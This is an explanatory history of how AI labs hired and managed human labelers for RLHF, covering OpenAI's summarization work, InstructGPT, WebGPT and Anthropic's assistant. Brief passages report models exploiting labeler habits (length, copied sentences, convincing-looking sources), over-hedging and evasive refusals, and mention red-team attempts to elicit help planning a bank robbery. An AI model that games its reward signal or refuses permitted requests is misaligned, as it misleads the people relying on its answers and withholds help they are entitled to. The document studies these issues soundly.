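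The comments helped the researchers check results that looked wrong, such as the labelers' preference for a news article's first three sentences over the human-written summary. In a sample of 143 judgments, the researchers found 20 in which the labeler had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on a 7-point scale. They read the explanations and thought they made sense. In 13 of the 20 cases the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were originally highlights from the news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline.

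A small number of people did much of the work. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) used the worker IDs in OpenAI's released data to study differences in taste. The 40 busiest labelers made 38,065 comparisons of summaries from supervised models (models trained to imitate human-written summaries), and the top ten made 23,299 of those. Ten people's habits therefore strongly influenced this data, though the researchers had presumably trained these people and decided to keep them.

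### Batches and drift

OpenAI trained reward models in four rounds, each time on every label it had collected so far. The published counts add up to about 10,800 comparisons for the first round, 41,900 for the second, 47,100 for the third and 64,700 for the last. The team had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to send to labelers, and chose what seemed best at the time.

Labelers' standards can shift over months of work as new people join and experienced people get used to the material. Stiennon and colleagues call this "labeler drift." To check for it, they included in most batches some pairs with one summary from a supervised model and one from the Reddit user who wrote the post. They tracked how often labelers preferred the model's summary, since a change in that rate would probably mean that labelers' preferences were changing. The rate stayed roughly constant, within the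 noise.

The check added little work because the same comparisons also served as training data. Pairs of a human summary and one from the main supervised models account for nearly 20,000 of the labels, or about three in ten. Unlike a benchmark task, the check also required no correct answers. But it could only detect changes that favored one summary in the pair over the other. For example, if labelers had become stricter about accuracy, and human and model summaries contained errors equally often, the share would hardly have changed.

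### How often people agreed

The team measured agreement by counting how often two people chose the same summary, leaving out cases where either was indifferent. Random guessing would give 50% agreement. The margins are one standard error.

| Who is compared | On which summaries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | Pairs from the 1.3-billion supervised model | 77 ± 2% |
| Two researchers | Pairs from the 1.3-billion supervised model | 73 ± 4% |
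| Two labelers | Pairs from the 1.3-billion supervised model | 69 ± 2% |
| Labeler and researcher | Whole training set (estimate) | 73 ± 3% |
| Two labelers | Whole training set | 72% |
| Labeler and researcher | Final evaluations on Reddit posts | 73 ± 3% |
| Two labelers | Final evaluations on Reddit posts | 73 ± 2% |

OpenAI's headline comparison is the 77% against the 73%. Taken literally, it means that labelers matched the researchers better than the researchers matched one another. The gap is smaller than its own margin of error, though, and there is a further reason for doubt. Suppose that everybody judges the same pairs independently. Then agreement between two groups has a ceiling, set by how consistent each group is internally. In the detailed figures Stiennon and colleagues give, labelers agreed with each other 18.6 points more often than chance, and researchers 23.4 points more.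 The ceiling is

$$50 + \sqrt{18.6 \times 23.4} \approx 71\%$$

The observed rate, 77.7% before rounding, is well above that. Some of the excess may be luck, since the researchers had labeled relatively few pairs. Or the labelers compared with researchers may have been better than average or had easier pairs. It is safer to conclude that a trained labeler predicted a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher did. That is still a large change from 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues found that they agreed with each other on Reddit summaries much more often than with labelers.

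Agreement depended heavily on the pair of summaries being compared. It was about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs, which were two varied samples from the same RLHF model. It was about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest pairs, which compared a supervised model's summary with the human-written one. For researchers, agreement ranged from about 65% to about 80% on the same kinds of pair.

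Comparing summaries got harder as the models improved. On summaries from the final 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, two labelers agreed only about 60% of the time, give or take 6 points. Despite that margin, the decline is plausible, because two competent summaries from the same model differ less in quality. If a lab keeps collecting labels on its latest model, the labels will probably become noisier, even if the labelers are as careful as before.

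When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. This could mean that most disagreements came from oversights, such as a missed detail in the post, that a short conversation could fix. Hagendorff and Fabi urge caution, because psychologists have long known that people in groups conform, and a shared answer isn't necessarily a better one. Asking the researchers to judge the same pairs again later, in private, would have helped to separate the two explanations. Conformity matters less if the aim is only to settle on one house standard that labelers can learn than if the 95% is meant as evidence that such questions have a right answer.

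### A four-to-three vote

Stiennon and colleagues published one of the comparisons that divided their labelers, between summaries of a post from a wedding-planning forum. The post's author is engaged, and her mother left when she was 14. On Friday she is supposed to look at wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law, and she fears she will cause offense by breaking down over not having a mother there. She also has trouble with her bridal party, because her best friend lives in another state and her sister, to whom she isn't close, feels entitled to be maid of honor.

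In Summary A, she is unsure whether to try on dresses and doubts that the bridal party can get things done. In Summary B, she expects to turn into "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The researchers judged A inaccurate, since the author never quite says that she doubts whether to try on dresses, and B entirely accurate but missing the essence of the post. The instructions put essence first and accuracy third, which tended to favor A, but they also said there was no fixed rule for such tradeoffs, so the three who chose B had not obviously made a mistake.

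If you pick two of these seven people at random, they agree 43% of the time, slightly less often than two people flipping coins. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent the vote well enough, as a gap of about 0.3 between the two scores. But the reward model would normally have seen only one of the seven answers, because OpenAI usually bought a single label per comparison in order to cover more of them. (Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.)

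The example is not typical. The team picked it from ten comparisons, each with at least four votes and at least 40% of the votes on each side, because it clearly showed the conflict between accuracy and coverage.

### What changed in the models

The 2020 models did not rely on copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured how many of a summary's two-word sequences also appear in the post. The share was 46% for the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, slightly below the 49% for a supervised model of the same size and well below the 61% for the language model before either kind of training. Labelers preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 70% of the time. They preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

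OpenAI changed several other things at the same time as its management of labelers, so the new management may not account for all of these results. It used larger models, filtered the human summaries better, and started RLHF from a model that had already learned to imitate those summaries. The last change alone might have prevented most of the copying, since the 2019 Reddit model that had learned by imitation before RLHF copied only 6% of its sentences. Nobody trained the 2020 models on 2019-style labels, which would have isolated the effect of the new management.

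The labelers still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. After the team adjusted for length, the 70% fell to 65%. The labelers who judged the finished models also came from the workforce that had trained them, a practice Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous. The researchers agreed with those judgments 73% of the time, which makes it less likely that the models had merely learned the labelers' quirks. OpenAI's next large project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), added held-out labelers, who judged the finished models but had produced none of the training data.

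### More labels or better ones

The team tried to improve the data further by discarding some labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

The likely reason is that a weak label still contains some information. A labeler who agrees with the researchers 65% of the time is right nearly twice as often as wrong, and if the errors are random, they partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, discarding a quarter of the data lowers accuracy by about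 half a point, so it helps only if the remaining labels are accurate enough to outweigh that loss.

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) later reported a compatible result after training new reward models on OpenAI's data. Training only on pairs that divided the labelers worked worst, but training on a mixture of divisive and clear pairs worked better than training on clear pairs alone.

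OpenAI still had reason to fire labelers. A company may as well use the labels it has already paid for, but the next hour's wages are better spent on a labeler who is right more often. The finding also applies only to scattered errors. When all the labelers share a habit, such as the 2019 preference for copied sentences, a model trained on more of their labels learns the habit more thoroughly.

Doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 points. Over the ranges the team tested, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons raised accuracy by a little over 3 points, while going from the smallest model to the largest raised it by about 11. This favors the view that RLHF's timing depended on better models more than on more labels, since a lab with plenty of labels but a small model would still have had a poor reward model. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward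 model agreed with researchers 78% of the time on pairs of summaries from the small supervised model, about as often as a labeler did. That comparison slightly favors the reward model, because it learned from many people's choices, which averaged out some of their individual errors.

### The people and the hours

Twenty-one labelers, about a quarter of the workforce, answered a voluntary and anonymous survey. OpenAI told them their answers would not affect hiring or firing.

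| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Women | 62% |
| American | 45% |
| Filipino | 30% |
| In their twenties | 43% |
| Aged 60 or over | 0% |
| University degree | about 86% |

South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India made up the remaining quarter of the nationalities, at 5% each, or one person per country. Hagendorff and Fabi describe the workforce as mostly in their twenties and infer that the summaries probably neglect what matters to older people. The survey doesn't quite support their description, since more than half the respondents were 30 or older. Their inference about the summaries is a reasonable worry, but nobody tested it. Only 21 labelers volunteered for the survey, so it is limited evidence about the other 60 or so.

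Stiennon and colleagues conceded that when people disagree about what a model should do, researchers' labels probably shouldn't be the gold standard, and that labs should hire labelers from the groups the model will affect. They thought it was fairly straightforward to decide what a model should do when summarizing. Hagendorff and Fabi disagreed, arguing that machine summaries may come to shape how people see the world.

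The training set took thousands of labeler hours, plus what the team calls significant researcher time. OpenAI did not test whether comparisons were the best use of that labor. Doing so would have meant paying people to spend a similar number of hours writing good summaries and then training a model to imitate them, which OpenAI decided would cost too much. Labelers also made separate comparisons and ratings to evaluate the models, which Stiennon and colleagues released along with the 64,832 comparisons in the main dataset.

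OpenAI kept this arrangement for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), a project on helping people find flaws in a model's answers. The labelers were again contractors paid by the hour, and the researchers sent them instructions and discussed tasks with them over Slack.

In the 2020 project, the suppliers mainly found people. OpenAI wrote the training, built the software, checked the work and decided whom to keep. It also put some effort into the hiring. Stiennon and colleagues thank Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, for helping with it, and they thank 36 of the contractors by name. This gives the market explanation mixed support. A lab could hire careful readers through at least three companies in 2020, but if it wanted labels its researchers agreed with, it still had to be willing to manage the readers itself. Paul Christiano led the team that did so, and the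 team was motivated partly by long-term concerns about AI safety, which gives the advocacy explanation some support. The acknowledgment doesn't show how much of the hiring depended on Barnes, or whether a team without those concerns would have made the same effort.

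## 2021 to 2022: forty contractors for InstructGPT

After its work on summaries, OpenAI wanted a model that could do whatever its customers asked. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, half as many as in 2020, and trained GPT-3 on their work to produce the InstructGPT models. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues describe the hiring and labeling in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The labelers had to judge a much wider range of text, some of it offensive or politically charged, so OpenAI chose them with a new screening test. Members of a comparison group that never took the test agreed with one another more often than the labelers who had passed it.

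### From summaries to customers' requests

Customers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, a service that lets outside software send text to a model and get text back. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, which often wasn't what the customer wanted. Given a request in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

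According to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), Scale AI's write-up of a talk by Ouyang, the team had been studying the problem for a while before OpenAI began selling GPT-3. Around the time the API launched, someone on the team suggested building a more user-friendly way to work with the models. Early results with reinforcement learning looked promising, and the team then put much more effort into it. This partly supports the advocacy explanation, since researchers who cared about the method were already working on it when OpenAI needed it for a product. But OpenAI needed it because GPT-3 was good enough to sell and still frustrating to use, which fits the model explanation at least as well.

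Only about 4% of the customers' requests were for summaries. About 57% asked the model to write something or to brainstorm, and the rest ranged from answering questions to sorting tweets by mood. Labelers in 2020 could check a summary against the post, but InstructGPT's labelers often had only a single line from a stranger and had to guess what the customer wanted, without knowing where the answer would appear. OpenAI told them to infer the customer's intention as well as they could and to skip a request if it was very unclear.

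Labelers ranked answers to prompts (the text a person gives the model), and about 7% of those prompts contained sensitive content. Someone who judges summaries of relationship posts well may still miss an insult aimed at a group they know little about, and the 2020 training would not have revealed that weakness.

### The screening test

OpenAI wanted labelers who were alert to the preferences of different groups and could recognize harmful outputs. It assessed candidates in four ways:

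1. Flagging sensitive text. The researchers collected prompts and outputs, some of which could provoke strong negative feelings because they were toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. They marked the sensitive ones themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed.
2. Ranking outputs. Candidates ranked several answers to a customer's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
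3. Writing answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers chose a few prompts that needed a nuanced reply, rated each candidate's answers from 1 to 7, and took the average.
4. Describing their own knowledge. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Ouyang and colleagues call them "soft" and made the final choice subjectively from anonymized results.

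The 75% cutoff for ranking was fairly demanding. In 2020 two researchers had agreed on only 73% of summary pairs, so a much higher cutoff might have excluded OpenAI's own staff. Chance also affects scores on a short test. On a test of 100 pairs, a candidate with a long-run agreement rate of 73% would reach 75% more than a third of the time, which is a good reason not to apply the cutoff rigidly.

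The flagging score is harder to interpret because it depends on how much of the material was sensitive. If at most a quarter was sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would match the researchers at least 75% of the time. The written answers were probably a better test of judgment, because candidates can't write a tactful reply to a difficult question by guessing.

OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content in many areas. For legal reasons, it couldn't use demographic criteria to hire people from many groups, so it asked candidates which groups they felt able to judge sensitive content about. This was a rather weak substitute, since a person can feel confident about a group and still be wrong.

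### Writing prompts, writing answers and ranking

The labelers' first job was to write prompts. OpenAI needed these because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which didn't follow them well. Labelers wrote three kinds:

- any task they could think of, as long as the tasks were varied;
- an instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets and their sentiments;
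- tasks based on what customers had said they wanted to do when they applied for access to the API.

To protect the applicants' privacy, a separate labeler read the applications and turned them into vague descriptions for the others to work from.

OpenAI used this material to train the first InstructGPT model, which it released to customers in beta in January 2021. Customers then sent it real instructions through the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI took at most about 200 prompts from each customer so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate. Labelers removed personal information from the prompts before the prompts went into the training set, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models.

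The second job was to write example answers, which GPT-3 then learned to imitate. The answers averaged 38 tokens, or about 30 words, for prompts the labelers had written and 88 tokens for customers' prompts. In total, the labelers wrote about 470,000 words of answers.

The third job was ranking answers to a prompt. A labeler read between four and nine answers, most of them from the model trained to imitate the labelers' own writing, and rated each from 1 to 7. The labeler also answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it contained violence, gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. The labeler then ranked all the answers, and OpenAI encouraged ties when two were about equally good.

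This table gives the number of prompts in each dataset. The team set aside the validation prompts to check the models during development.

| Dataset | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers, training | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Example answers, validation | 1,550 | 103 |
| Rankings, training | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Rankings, validation | 3,488 | 14,399 |
| Reinforcement learning, training | 0 | 31,144 |
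| Reinforcement learning, validation | 0 | 16,185 |

Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts for the example answers used in training, while customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the rankings. The labelers' total of 11,295 prompts is somewhat inflated because OpenAI made several training examples out of one instruction. If a labeler wrote an instruction with five worked examples, OpenAI could make five training examples by hiding each answer in turn and having the model supply it.

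The reinforcement learning prompts needed no labels, since the reward model scored the answers. The labelers ranked answers to about 51,000 prompts, including the validation set. If 40 people shared this work equally, each did nearly 1,300 rankings, in addition to the writing and the final evaluations.

### How one ranking becomes 36 comparisons

A reward model learns from pairs, and a ranking contains many of them. Suppose that a labeler ranks four answers in the order B, D, A, C. The labeler has then said that B beats D, A and C, that D beats A and C, and that A beats C, which makes six comparisons. In general a ranking of K answers gives

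$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 training rankings therefore contain between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less the ties, which OpenAI discarded. Even the lower figure is about three times the 2020 total.

Ranking nine answers takes much less reading than judging them in 36 separate pairs, which would require a labeler to read each answer eight times and the prompt 36 times. A labeler who ranks them can read each answer once and then go back to the close cases.

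The pairs provide less information than the same number of separate judgments, though. Once a labeler has put B above D and D above A, comparing B with A adds nothing. All 36 pairs also come from one person's reading of one prompt, so if the labeler misunderstood it, many may be wrong at once.

This caused trouble in training. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, each answer could turn up in as many as eight separate updates to the reward model. The model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the particular answers it had seen at the expense of predicting people's choices on new ones. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their penalties:

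$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler ranked higher, and y_l is the one ranked lower. The function σ turns the gap between their scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. Processing all the pairs from a ranking together also saved computing time, because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

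### Different priorities in training and evaluation

OpenAI asked labelers to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the customer's intention, even if the question is badly worded, and doesn't ramble. A truthful answer doesn't invent details or go along with a false premise. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she didn't. Replying that the reasons are unclear counts as misleading. A harmless answer doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm, for example by giving bad real-world advice.

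Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict, most obviously when a customer asks for something harmful. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the customer first when they produced training data. For the final evaluations, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more.

Ouyang and colleagues say the evaluation order reflects what they really cared about. They didn't use it in training because the model would then have had to learn when to refuse, a problem they left for later. Different applications carry different risks, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may start refusing innocent ones.

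Even in the final evaluations, labelers could prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as a loan application or medical advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that labelers ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. When two answers were about equally helpful but harmful in different ways, labelers were to consider which would do more harm to the people affected, and to mark a tie if they couldn't tell.

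The reversal makes the evaluation more convincing in one respect. The labelers judged the models by a standard that training had not put first, so the results don't just reflect how well the models had learned the training priorities. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, even though truthfulness had come second in training. But those priorities had a drawback with harmful requests. InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible.

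OpenAI's instructions also asked labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. It also listed theories about why people should eat socks after meditating. The researchers attribute that failure to the training prompts, few of which contained false premises, rather than to the labelers.

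OpenAI changed the instructions during the project as it found parts that were confusing or inconsistent. At one stage it asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but it dropped the question because answering required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. The excerpts in the paper come from the final evaluations, so readers can't see most of what OpenAI told labelers during training. OpenAI later published such guidance in its *Model Spec* (2024), which drew partly on documents from its earlier RLHF work and was meant to guide both researchers and labelers.

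### A small team, and one opinion per comparison

OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could communicate closely with contractors who did the work full-time. It trained recruits and answered their questions using the same methods as in 2020. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a project between the 2020 work and InstructGPT, a second labeler often gave detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first could reply. Such exchanges are harder to manage with hundreds of people.

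Close contact between researchers and labelers was especially useful here because customers' requests repeatedly included cases the instructions didn't cover. When a labeler asked about one in the shared chat room, the whole team could see the researchers' answer.

As in 2020, OpenAI sent most comparisons to only one labeler to save money, so it usually couldn't tell whether others would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues note that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, it might be better to give more weight to labelers from that group than to follow the average. To do this, OpenAI would have needed more than one label per comparison and to know which labelers belonged to the group.

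The labelers were generalists. OpenAI generally told them to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked, though they sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. None of them was a programmer, according to Andresen, yet InstructGPT got better at answering questions about code. Ouyang thought this might be due to the variety of the customers' requests.

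### The unscreened labelers agreed more

The held-out labelers, who produced no training data, came from the same two suppliers but did not take the screening test. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and the held-out labelers 77.3% (±1.3 points). The combined margin is about 2 points, so the 4.7-point gap is probably not due to chance.

This seems to raise doubts about the screening test. OpenAI had chosen the training labelers partly for agreeing with researchers, and people who agree with the same researchers should tend to agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues report both figures as evidence of high agreement and don't explain the gap.

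The most likely reason is that the two groups judged different things. In 2020, agreement had depended heavily on which summaries people compared. The held-out labelers only evaluated models, and some of their comparisons included the original GPT-3, whose failures are often easy to spot. The training labelers spent much of their time ranking several answers from the same model, which is harder. They also worked under two sets of priorities. The paper doesn't specify which comparisons each figure covers, so a difference in difficulty could account for the whole gap.

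Another possibility is that the test selected people who disagree more. OpenAI wanted labelers who noticed subtle problems and knew about different groups. Two such people may notice different problems in the same answer, while two less attentive people may both pick whichever answer reads better. The 2019 labelers shared a preference for copied sentences, which showed that a group can agree without being good at the task.

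The overall agreement rate was also a poor measure of whether the screening test had its intended effect. Sensitive content appeared in only about 7% of the ranking prompts. If screening had raised agreement on those prompts by 20 points, a very large gain, the overall rate would have risen by only 1.4 points.

So the figures provide no evidence that the test worked, though they don't show that it failed. To find out, OpenAI could have given both groups the same sensitive prompts and compared their answers with the researchers' or, better, with those of people from the groups affected.

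### Did the models learn forty people's tastes?

The held-out labelers mainly served to check whether InstructGPT had merely learned what its own labelers liked. The training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given examples of good answers. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

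That is reasonably good evidence that the model had not just picked up the quirks of 40 individuals, since such a model would have done worse with new people. However, both groups came from Upwork and Scale and did paid work for the same client. If contractors of this kind share a taste that customers don't, such as a liking for confident or polite answers, the held-out labelers would have had it too.

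The team ran a second test on the reward model alone. They split the labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, and tested how well it predicted the fifth group's choices. They left out each group in turn, with three training runs each time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the left-out group.

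Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model's advantage over guessing fell from 22.4 points to 19.6, a loss of one eighth. Most of what it had learned therefore also applied to the other labelers. Its 72.4% accuracy was about the rate at which the training labelers agreed with each other, so a reward model probably could not have predicted their choices much better. But because OpenAI had screened and instructed all five groups in the same way, the test could detect whether a model had learned one person's preferences but not whether it had learned preferences the whole team acquired from the researchers.

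### Who answered the survey

OpenAI sent its labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied, a little under half of the team.

| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Men | 50% |
| Women | 44% |
| Nonbinary or other | 6% |
| Filipino | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% |
| American | 17% |
| Under 35 | 74% |
| Aged 65 or over | 0% |
| University degree | 89% |

The other nationalities were Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean, with apparently one person each. Ouyang and colleagues describe the labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but Americans and Filipinos made up only 39% of the respondents. The description may come from the question on ethnicity, where 53% chose Southeast Asian. The listed answers did not include South Asian, so the Bangladeshis may have chosen Southeast Asian as the nearest option.

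All of the respondents said the instructions were clear and that they were glad to have done the task. Most thought the pay was fair, and about a third found the work repetitive. People who enjoy a job are more likely to fill in a voluntary survey about it, so the half of the team that didn't respond may have been less happy.

### Whose preferences the models learned

Ouyang and colleagues describe several groups whose preferences shaped InstructGPT, and avoid claiming that it learned "human values." The labelers wrote the answers and made the rankings. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled unclear cases, so the labelers were partly applying the researchers' preferences. Customers chose the prompts, and their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company might want a model that keeps people on its site for as long as possible.

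The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist. The first people on it were OpenAI employees, so the list grew from the company's own contacts. Ouyang and colleagues set out to show that the method could fit a model to one particular group for one particular use. They don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they think it's impossible to satisfy everyone at once.

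This is more modest than the 2020 aim of matching the researchers' judgment. Stiennon and colleagues had already doubted that their aim would suit more contested tasks.

### Familiar names

The InstructGPT paper thanks 39 labelers by name. At least six of them are also among the contractors Stiennon and colleagues thanked in 2020. The overlap may be larger, since the 2020 acknowledgments name fewer than half of that project's workforce.

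Returning workers already knew from earlier work for OpenAI how the company wanted them to compare outputs. OpenAI could ask for them again instead of relying on a supplier to find others with the same experience, who would be hard to find.

This project offers little support for the market explanation. The range of tasks was far wider than in 2020, yet OpenAI used half as many people and found them through two of the same suppliers. Headcounts can mislead, since 40 people working full-time may do more than 80 working occasionally, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have needed a larger market than already existed. It may have needed more capable workers, if few applicants could pass the screening test, but it didn't publish how many people it tested to find its 40.

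## WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant: two more teams hire from the same markets

OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers, taught them its standards and kept answering their questions, but it didn't test how much of this the models needed. Two projects from the same period provide some evidence. For WebGPT, another OpenAI model, labelers followed a seven-step procedure and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff had just founded, hired people on Mechanical Turk and Upwork and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. Its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, but Anthropic still trained a useful assistant on their labels.

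### Checking answers against sources

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could use a text-only web browser. Given a question, it searched Bing, opened pages, copied passages, and wrote an answer that cited them. Almost all the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) first trained the model to imitate people using the browser, then trained a reward model on comparisons of its answers.

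The sources were partly for the labelers' benefit. Someone choosing between two explanations of a technical subject often can't tell which is true without researching it, and two people who do the research may reach different conclusions. OpenAI therefore didn't ask labelers whether a claim was true. It asked whether the claim was "supported," meaning that it was common knowledge or that a reliable reference backed it up. A comparison went like this:

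1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or the model shouldn't answer it.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any references the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well supported and how relevant it is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, useful information and coherence.
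7. Choose the more useful answer overall, on a 5-point scale.

One of WebGPT's answers, on why people came to regard certain words as "bad," shows why this took ten minutes. It runs to about 130 words and comes with five passages from three websites, although it cites only two of them. A labeler had to read all this, match each claim to a passage, and then do the same for a second answer. By contrast, the 2017 contractors had needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare two video clips.

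OpenAI trained the reward model only on the final choice and ignored the difference between "better" and "much better." The team tried having the reward model also predict some of the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, labelers had to complete the whole procedure for only 10% of comparisons. For the rest, they could skip everything except the final choice. Comparisons still took about ten minutes on average, so either the reading took most of the time or labelers often did the optional steps anyway.

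Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that judging support instead of truth rewards a model for picking sources that labelers will find convincing, even if those sources don't represent the evidence fairly. WebGPT showed early signs of this, usually accepting whatever assumptions a question contained.

### Fifty-six contractors, five of whom did half the work

OpenAI first hired freelancers from Upwork, then used Surge AI, a managed vendor, to collect more data. Ten people from Upwork supplied about 25% of the data, and 46 from Surge supplied about 75%. Most of these contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. OpenAI paid them by the hour and gave them a video and a detailed instruction document.

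Candidates went through a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every labeler. By the end, researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If one person chose an answer and the other called a tie, that counted as half an agreement.

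Nakano and colleagues argue that references make labelers agree more, because checking a claim against a source is a clearer task than checking it against the world. This is plausible, but they didn't measure agreement on answers without references. The agreement rates for WebGPT are about the same as those for OpenAI's summaries and for InstructGPT.

The project collected 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations, which were recordings of people answering questions with the browser. At about 10 minutes per comparison and 15 per demonstration, this took roughly 5,100 hours. The top five contractors provided about half the data, so they probably averaged around 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work. OpenAI turned to a vendor when it wanted to expand, which gives the market explanation some support, but it did not need many people.

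In a survey sent to every contractor who had completed at least 32 tasks, OpenAI asked whether they had found any shortcuts. This was a sensible question after the 2019 experience with labelers who picked the longest option. The paper doesn't include the answers to that question, but it reports that the vast majority enjoyed the work.

WebGPT's best version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. For a comparison with the top-voted Reddit answers, OpenAI removed the references, hired new contractors who hadn't seen the detailed instructions, and gave them a much shorter guide. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. Their judgments don't show whether the long instructions improved agreement, because OpenAI published no agreement rate for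 them and they were judging different material.

### Chatting with Anthropic's models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons through conversation. Workers typed a message asking for help with any task they liked and got two replies. They picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strong their preference was, and Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences.

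In a second version of the task, called red teaming, workers tried to make the model behave badly, for example by getting it to help plan a bank robbery. Here they picked the more harmful reply.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
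| RLHF models | 22,000 | 0 |

The total is 162,000, about two and a half times the number in OpenAI's 2020 summary dataset. Anthropic gathered the last group over about five weeks, retraining its models roughly once a week on the new labels. It called this "online" training, though it collected the labels in short batches.

Having workers choose the more harmful reply turned out to be a mistake for training. Each conversation continued from the worse reply and became steadily more harmful, so the data contained few examples of a model handling a harmful request well. The models learned to avoid such requests but not how to respond constructively. Bai and colleagues advise others to have workers choose the better reply.

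Anthropic's workers also had to wait for the model to reply during chats, whereas in 2019 OpenAI's training had to wait for labelers. Replies took longer when the model wrote 16 and showed only the best. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned a fixed amount per task, so slow replies cost them money. After they complained, Anthropic raised the rate.

### Choosing people by how they write

Anthropic started with workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with good records. It also tried the general and international workforce, but their data looked considerably worse in spot-checks.

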